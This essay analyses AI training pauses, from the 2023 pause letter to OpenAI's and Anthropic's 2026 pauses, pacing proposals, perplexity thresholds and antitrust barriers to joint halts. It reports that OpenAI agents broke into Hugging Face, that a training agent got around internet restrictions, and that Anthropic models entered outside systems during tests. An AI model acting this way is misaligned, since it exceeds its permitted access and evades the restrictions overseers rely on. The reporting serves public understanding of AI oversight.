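OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. The Decoder (2023) collected three statements by Altman that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, which together cover the full pause period the letter requested. His May 16 statement deserves the most weight because he made it under oath, beside a signatory of the letter, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). A Morgan Stanley analysis from February used Nvidia's financial data to claim that GPT-5 was already in training, but an inference from chip sales is weaker evidence than sworn testimony by the person in charge.

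However, because a company chooses its own model names, a promise about "GPT-5" does not rule out a strong model under another name. Altman also described only OpenAI's current plans, which he could change at any time and nobody outside the company could check.

Sam Altman's reasons for not hurrying to start GPT-5 had little to do with the letter. He said in June that OpenAI still needed new ideas before it could start work on the model, although he also mentioned safety audits. In April he had given a more general reason, that OpenAI would improve its models in ways other than making them bigger. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying "I think we're at the end of the era" of giant models.

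OpenAI's release history also suggests that it would have waited even without the letter. Epoch AI dates GPT-3 to May 2020, GPT-4 to March 2023 and GPT-5 to August 2025. The gap after GPT-4 was about 29 months, five months shorter than the one before it. Any delay the letter caused to GPT-5 was too small to show up in this sequence, and OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

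### Why GPT-4 led for a year

The strongest evidence for a slowdown is how long GPT-4 remained the most capable model. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. The record might look much the same if developers had quietly stopped training stronger models in March 2023.

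The index somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, which shortens several of the later leads. Epoch also has no public scores for models released before 2023, so the index has no baseline from before the letter. Epoch thinks it unlikely that earlier models held such long leads, but bases this on provisional and highly uncertain scores.

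Compliance with the letter could not explain all of GPT-4's lead. Even if the letter had held back every rival for its full 184-day term, GPT-4 would still have led for 168 days without that delay, far longer than any model has led since.

A simpler explanation is that rivals were still catching up. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it. A competitor that finished an equally good model on the day of GPT-4's release, and tested it for as long, would not have released it until mid-September. That delay alone accounts for half the lead. Google and Anthropic appear to have been even further behind.

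A chip shortage is the third possible explanation. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. Nvidia's data-center revenue nearly tripled in a year, so supply was growing fast, but new chips take months to install and connect. Google was less exposed because it also designs its own chips, yet it still failed to pass GPT-4 in 2023. A shortage of Nvidia hardware therefore cannot be the whole explanation either.

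| Observation | If developers complied | If rivals were catching up | If chips were short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reported no GPT-5 run | Expected | Unexplained, as OpenAI was already ahead | Possible |
| Google kept training Gemini | Contrary, at least for Google | Expected | Possible, as Google had its own chips |
| Nvidia's data-center sales nearly tripled | Surprising, unless the chips were for inference | Expected | Expected, if demand still exceeded supply |
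| A rival ended GPT-4's lead, five months after the letter's term | Possible, if training resumed in September | Expected | Possible, once new chips arrived |

The last row is less helpful than it looks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That could be consistent with compliance, since training runs started after September 2023 would have produced finished models around then. But Epoch notes that the change also roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which could explain it without the letter. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

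Company records of when each large training run began in 2023, and how busy each training cluster was, could show whether developers complied with the pause letter or were short of chips. A company that complied would have had idle chips that summer or moved them to other work, while a company short of chips would have had none to spare. Based on public information, the time rivals needed to catch up probably explains most of GPT-4's lead, and scarce chips explain some of the rest. There is no sign that compliance contributed, and OpenAI is the only company that may have complied.

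### What the organizers and critics said later

The letter's organizers do not claim that any developer paused. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, making vast investments in infrastructure for still larger systems. He concluded that somebody outside the companies would have to impose safety on them.

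Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the letter on other grounds. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe debating one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, described a similar aim. Yet in March the institute had called a pause by the racing companies its "central hope". Tegmark may have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but his account deserves some skepticism because he emphasized debate only after the letter's main request had failed.

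The debate changed after the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In September 2023, Marcus still complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed. Within a year of the letter, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act.

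It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. European officials had drafted their law before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have attracted politicians' attention anyway. The letter probably made it easier for scientists and politicians to speak openly about slowing down, which was Tegmark's stated purpose. None of the measures that Aguirre lists stopped a training run.

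### From a request to a binding halt

The letter is good evidence that a public appeal, even one with famous signatories and wide press coverage, does not stop companies in a race. Its fallback was a government moratorium, which no government imposed. The letter is much weaker evidence about a halt that binds everyone, because companies that would stop if their rivals did and companies that would never stop both keep training when nobody can guarantee what their rivals will do.

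The letter's failure to produce a pause is only weak evidence that developers would reject a binding halt. In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading developers would accept one. If willing developers had a 5% chance of pausing in response to an unenforced letter, and unwilling ones had none, seeing no pause should lower the observer's estimate to about 49%. The drop would be larger only if the letter had a real chance of success, and Tegmark did not think it did.

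Even an enforced pause would affect developers unevenly, because any fixed start date will catch them at different stages. A six-month pause in March 2023 would have barely affected OpenAI, which had just released a model and had no plans to train the next one, while Google would have had to interrupt Gemini partway through training. Developers in the middle of a run will have the most reason to resist. An agreement could let them finish first, but then a new round of frontier models would be trained before the pause began.

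Italy's data-protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. The Decoder reported that the company had until the end of April to comply with European privacy law. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on April 28. A regulator with legal power therefore got a response within four weeks of a kind that the pause letter did not get with more than 27,000 signatures. But the order affected only one product in one country, and a company can accept losing Italian users for four weeks far more easily than stopping frontier training for six months.

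## The pauses AI companies made in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies paused some of their frontier training without a regulator requiring it. OpenAI did so in August and again in September. Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning in the summer, then delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January |
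|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run | Training, tests and tool use with the most capable models (wording unclear) | Higher-risk RL environments; some cybersecurity tests | The start of pretraining for the next model |
| What continued | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, products | Presumably work on weaker models | Presumably all other training | Smaller-scale research, products |
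| Stated reason | A break-in by OpenAI's agents; a new model's hacking abilities | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | Models entered outside systems during tests | Protection against theft; better alignment |
| Planned length | No public plan | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | No public plan | At least six weeks |
| Actual length | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Unclear | Several weeks | Still running in early December |
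| Who could check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, which faces legal risk if its prospectus is false |
| What rivals did | Anthropic saw no need for such a pause | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI paused some RL for its own reasons | Google released a series of new models |

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI made its first pause public on August 18. During a test in July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

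In its August 18 post, OpenAI described a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. Its staff used the time to secure their research environments and test them for weaknesses. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote about the two weeks in the past tense, and 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of the work had already resumed. Outsiders therefore could not observe the pause as it happened.

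The disruption went well beyond RL. After the break-in, OpenAI also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It then let jobs restart case by case, and in mid-August many were still waiting for more secure environments. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," said Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, according to Forkast.

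OpenAI's own accounts of the largest run do not quite match. In August the company called it "planned", which suggests that the run had not begun. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" the run on August 28, after meeting new safety and security requirements. OpenAI therefore interrupted a very expensive run if it was already under way, and only postponed one if it was not. The hold lasted at most 38 days if it began no earlier than July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. OpenAI also had reasons besides security. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behavior its developers had not intended.

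The pause had little effect on Astra's release. Altman had said that it would affect more distant models, and Astra came out on September 3, six days after the paused run restarted. Astra came from a different run, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes as OpenAI's largest so far, on more than 100,000 chips. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that safety testers had told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI's condition for restarting was the security of its training environment, so it could meet that condition without settling whether Astra was safe.

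The new safeguards may delay OpenAI's work more than the pause did. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, and RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before it can be rewarded. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do only about 83% as much monitored work as before, a loss of almost nine weeks of such work over a year. Pretraining and other work without tools would not be affected. The rules also call for very short pauses. If researchers cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

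### The wider pause in September

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, because a model that only predicts text uses no tools. If it applies only to inference, as the press generally understood it, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, which would make this the broadest company pause of the year.

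It is unclear whether or when this pause ended. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halted rollout doesn't show whether training had resumed. About a month later, TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was already waiting for version 6.2 of Astra. OpenAI may have been training again by then, but one blogger's expectation is weak evidence.

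### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic found in July that its models had entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspended some tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks), according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, gives the length of the RL pause as several weeks.

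Less than two weeks before that post, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Although that claim sounds awkward in hindsight, it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that an error had left a test environment connected to the internet and that its models had not tried to evade human oversight. On that account, Anthropic's pause dealt with faulty test conditions.

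The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic may have overlapped, but this can't be confirmed because neither company has published exact start dates for the work it stopped. Each company was responding to its own incidents, so the pauses were not coordinated even if they overlapped.

### The pretraining run that did not start in November

Anthropic first disclosed its next pause in the prospectus it filed on October 26. It told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to prevent theft of its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model works. Amodei gave more detail on November 30 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would move it again if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI quotes Amodei's explanation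 that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not reacting to a specific incident.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the delay as a pause in training that had lasted more than a month. If Amodei's dates are right, that description is wrong, because the original November start was still ahead in late October and Anthropic postponed the run before it began. The start moved by at least six weeks, from an unspecified day in November to an unspecified day in January, so the delay could last 6 to 13 weeks, and nobody could yet measure it in early December.

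Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Taking that many people off capabilities work probably slows Anthropic beyond the delay to one training run.

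Separately, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had released the updated models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls the delay substantial because the gaps between developers are narrow. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Against Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up 12% to 23%. Anthropic could therefore lose its place among American companies while the American lead over China barely changed.

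The actual loss should be less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. If that research recovered a third of the time, for example, Anthropic would lose four weeks.

AI progress has also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks of progress now equals twelve weeks of progress then, which supports Amodei. But the delay still looks small beside the acceleration, because even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would achieve as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once did in 92. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and at 1.3 times, those 46 weeks would still match about 60 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,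 so the estimate deserves some caution.

### The 14-day wait

In the November essay, Amodei also announced the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares a mandatory waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would keep AI-driven research from speeding itself up uncontrollably and give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier company.

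The rule probably slows Anthropic very little, because its researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 13 weeks, and each one makes research 20% faster than the model before it. Without the rule, 13 weeks with the new model produce as much research as 15.6 weeks with the old one. With the rule, the company works for two weeks at the old speed and eleven at the new one, equivalent to 15.2 weeks with the old model, so it loses less than 3% of its progress. The loss would be larger if models arrived more often or improved by bigger steps, which is also when slowing down would matter most.

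The rule's effect depends heavily on how Anthropic applies the exemption for safety research. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, could make a model safer but also make the next training run more efficient. Tech Trenches complains that the company decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day rule or records which jobs used the new model. Amodei, who calls the rule an experiment, suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which work qualifies.

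### Checking a pause from outside

Outsiders had no way to confirm OpenAI's August pause either. 刘 reports that some commenters asked that month what evidence would let users verify the company's claims. Others suspected the pause was marketing, or worried that companies could start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. That is hard to rule out, because stopping a disappointing run may look the same from outside as stopping a dangerous one.

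Anthropic's delay has somewhat better support because the prospectus disclosed it five weeks before the essay, so Amodei did not invent it for his November argument. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a business risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be true, since a company may accept a commercial cost to be safer. The more serious problem is still that outsiders cannot check the dates, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for the run to begin.

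Someone with access to the company could check much of this by comparing training schedules with records of computing cluster activity. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, apparently including the period when the company decided on the delay, but they estimated how fast its models were improving. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In his review of the November essay, TheZvi writes that neither has fully kept that promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator would also need permission to publish the dates for the public to learn them.

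### Why the companies stopped alone

None of the four pauses depended on a rival stopping. When Altman announced the August pause, he said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports. OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to its own safeguards. Anthropic tied its January start to its own progress, and the published accounts of its summer pause mention no condition about competitors.

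Anthropic and OpenAI both paused on their own even though they had said that competition limited what they could do alone. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if it could not be sure its models would be safe. Semafor reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2025 OpenAI had revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic also pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same, but that pledge has not stopped any training so far.

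Each company could pause alone without losing much because the pauses were limited. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, while Astra was almost ready for release. Anthropic delayed the start of a run and kept selling its existing models. Each company could also resume whenever it liked, which made stopping less risky. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that the companies would accept a halt to all frontier training if they could not decide for themselves when to resume.

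A binding halt would remove some of the pressure that kept these pauses short. 80,000 Hours argues that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release better models and attract customers, investors and researchers. If every company stopped, that disadvantage would mostly disappear, and a company willing to wait six weeks alone might accept six months. But each company would also have to let others inspect its work and trust them not to train in secret. The 2026 pauses did not test either condition, so they are not a reliable guide to how long a binding halt would last.

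Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example, because companies compete for employees and customers who care about them. OpenAI gave this some support when it matched Anthropic's promises about outside evaluators. Pauses have not spread as clearly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta, which was speeding up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, a period that included Anthropic's disclosure to investors and the month when its own run should have started.

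Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) after the summer pauses that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The pauses show that a developer can hold back a large training run and still release competitive products. It is still unclear what a company would do if it suspected that a rival had secretly resumed training, because no company had promised a rival that it would stop.

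## What companies and governments say they would accept

Public statements about slowing AI mix up support for an option to pause, for pacing, and for a stop. A developer can support an option to pause while training at full speed, because the option only requires the means to stop later, such as inspection and an agreed trigger. Pacing means accepting slower progress now. A stop means ending frontier training immediately, which no leading developer had called for by early December 2026.

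| Who | Option to pause later | Pacing now | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, preferably by law | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same |
| OpenAI | Yes, by backing its employees' July statement | Yes | Shared limits that rivals also keep |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Its chief executive agreed, according to a lawsuit | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Elon Musk agreed | Unclear |
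| Meta | Unclear | Unclear, though it accepts voluntary audits | Unclear |
| President Trump | No | No | The United States stays ahead of China |
| *China Daily*, a state newspaper | Unclear | Objects to the American plan | China is included |

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. In June, it wrote in an essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

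The essay also set out what a meaningful pause would need, none of which the 2023 open letter had settled. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

Anthropic said what it expected to do but did not promise to do it, and it could meet the terms of its offer by slowing down without stopping. It also did not define "near the frontier". If the phrase covers Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind, a single holdout in the US or China would release Anthropic from the offer.

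Amodei was asking the government for much less at the time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted mandatory testing for the most serious risks and thought more aggressive regulation might become necessary later.

### How pacing became the common position

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Inc. Russia. Sam Altman said in a podcast around then that the hard part was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that in September he told OpenAI's staff the company might pace its work together with several other labs, but that some might refuse.

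Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on September 12. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, divides his plan into three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which each company can do alone. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, which might cover computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement to non-democratic countries, with inspections.

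Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Two days later Altman narrowed his endorsement, writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that OpenAI would need the government's help mainly with international coordination, and that the labs should first do what they could on their own.

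Google, Meta and xAI have committed to less. Neither Musk's endorsement nor the one attributed to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, included terms for a pause. Google has also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

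### A longer wait and a power to block training

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports. The promise resembles the one Anthropic dropped in February because Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

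Although Amodei rejects a pause, he wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones, with an exemption for safety work. A company that trains a new model every 13 weeks and gains 20% in research speed each time would lose about 11% of its progress with a 60-day wait and about 16% with a 90-day wait, compared with less than 3% under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

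That is clearly pacing, since training continues throughout. But a company might avoid the wait by splitting one big improvement into several small ones, none of which makes a model "much more capable". The agency in charge could also extend the period, and a very long extension would stop companies from using their best models to advance AI, though human researchers and older models could continue that work.

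Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard for its capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power but proposes no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the values.

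Like OpenAI's proposed thresholds, such a standard could halt every leading American developer at once. Amodei therefore rejects a pause as a policy but would give a regulator the power to impose one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, sees the regulator as the plan's weak point. He complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it off.

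### Pachocki's shared thresholds

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for such limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over a text is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions.

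The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports internal OpenAI scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects other powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

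He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. If the limit were 0.70, a developer at 0.76 could still improve by three-quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before it had to stop.

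A developer can track perplexity during a training run and halt when it nears the limit, which is harder with a test of dangerous abilities. But OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. An outside evaluator would need a common test set that no developer had trained on, and even then the limit would mainly restrain pretraining.

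Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's AI chief have also raised doubts about the metric, according to PYMNTS. Neither Pachocki's post nor the coverage cited by The Vanguard USA mentions another developer agreeing to the limits.

Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in their statement of November 30. They complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. That is the strongest language about stopping from any large developer. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company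 that broke the rules.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has rejected even pacing AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* quotes his reason for staying ahead of China: "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes that, he has no reason to accept a halt that covers only American companies. A halt that also bound China would answer his objection about losing the race, but he has not offered to join one.

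On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

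Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says the 308-word text has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The accord gives nobody the authority to order a halt to training, but its auditors could make a later halt easier to confirm because they would already be checking companies' training controls.

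Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than a pause, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so AI bills may have a better chance of reaching a vote. Trump could still veto them, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Tom's Hardware quotes the state-owned *China Daily* calling Amodei's September plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". These objections are about who writes the rules, so they leave room for a deal that China helps to draft. But the newspaper's commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government to one.

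Amodei's terms make Chinese participation harder. Diario TI reports that he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips and limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centers. China would have to accept limits on its training without getting the hardware to catch up afterwards. The controls also protect the American lead that makes slowing down tolerable to Washington, so dropping them to win over China could reduce American support.

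### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Competition law could stop American companies from agreeing to pause even if all of them wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' motives. A court could classify a joint pause as a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing products.

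Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on design. In their scheme, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and developers of similar models then pause too. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

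A binding commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause credible, but they would also be the best evidence in an antitrust case that competitors had made an agreement. Anthropic's offer has this problem because it depends on verification.

A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to consider a safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that price competition led to dangerous work. The Court treated that defense as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that AI may be different because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company that relied on that distinction would risk years of litigation.

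Antitrust officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate it and has invited the labs to bring him their concerns. A predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

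These reassurances mostly concern sharing information about threats, which the agencies had already approved for cybersecurity in 2014. Mondaq warns that a coordinated slowdown is legally riskier because it affects output and release dates. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

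Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He fears the combination would protect them from new competitors. His suspicion has some basis, because a rule that slows everyone also keeps the leading companies ahead. But Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier developers, which would exempt most smaller companies until they caught up.

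### The lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, in federal court in California on September 18. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The subscribers say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

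The plaintiffs will have to show that an essay and several public replies amount to an agreement, which looks difficult because the replies contain no dates, limits or promises. They also trace the coordination to the July statement, but its signers were employees. Harm may also be hard to prove, because the companies kept releasing new models.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage a stronger agreement, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their damages. As a hypothetical example, if a pause made ten million subscriptions worth $2 less each month for six months, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. A large developer could afford that, but a pause contract would give plaintiffs the evidence of an agreement that they now lack.

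### Whether the White House accord is a waiver

In the accord, the companies agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Companies could cite this as evidence that the president invited them to cooperate on safety, but doing so would not help much with a pause because the agreed controls do not include slowing down.

The accord also lacks the legal force of an exemption. According to Mondaq, even formal agency guidance governs only how that agency enforces the law. Such guidance cannot create an exemption that Congress did not write, though a court may find it persuasive. A voluntary statement signed by the president should carry less weight than that.

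| Legal step | Who can take it | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private and state lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Already signed | None on paper | None |
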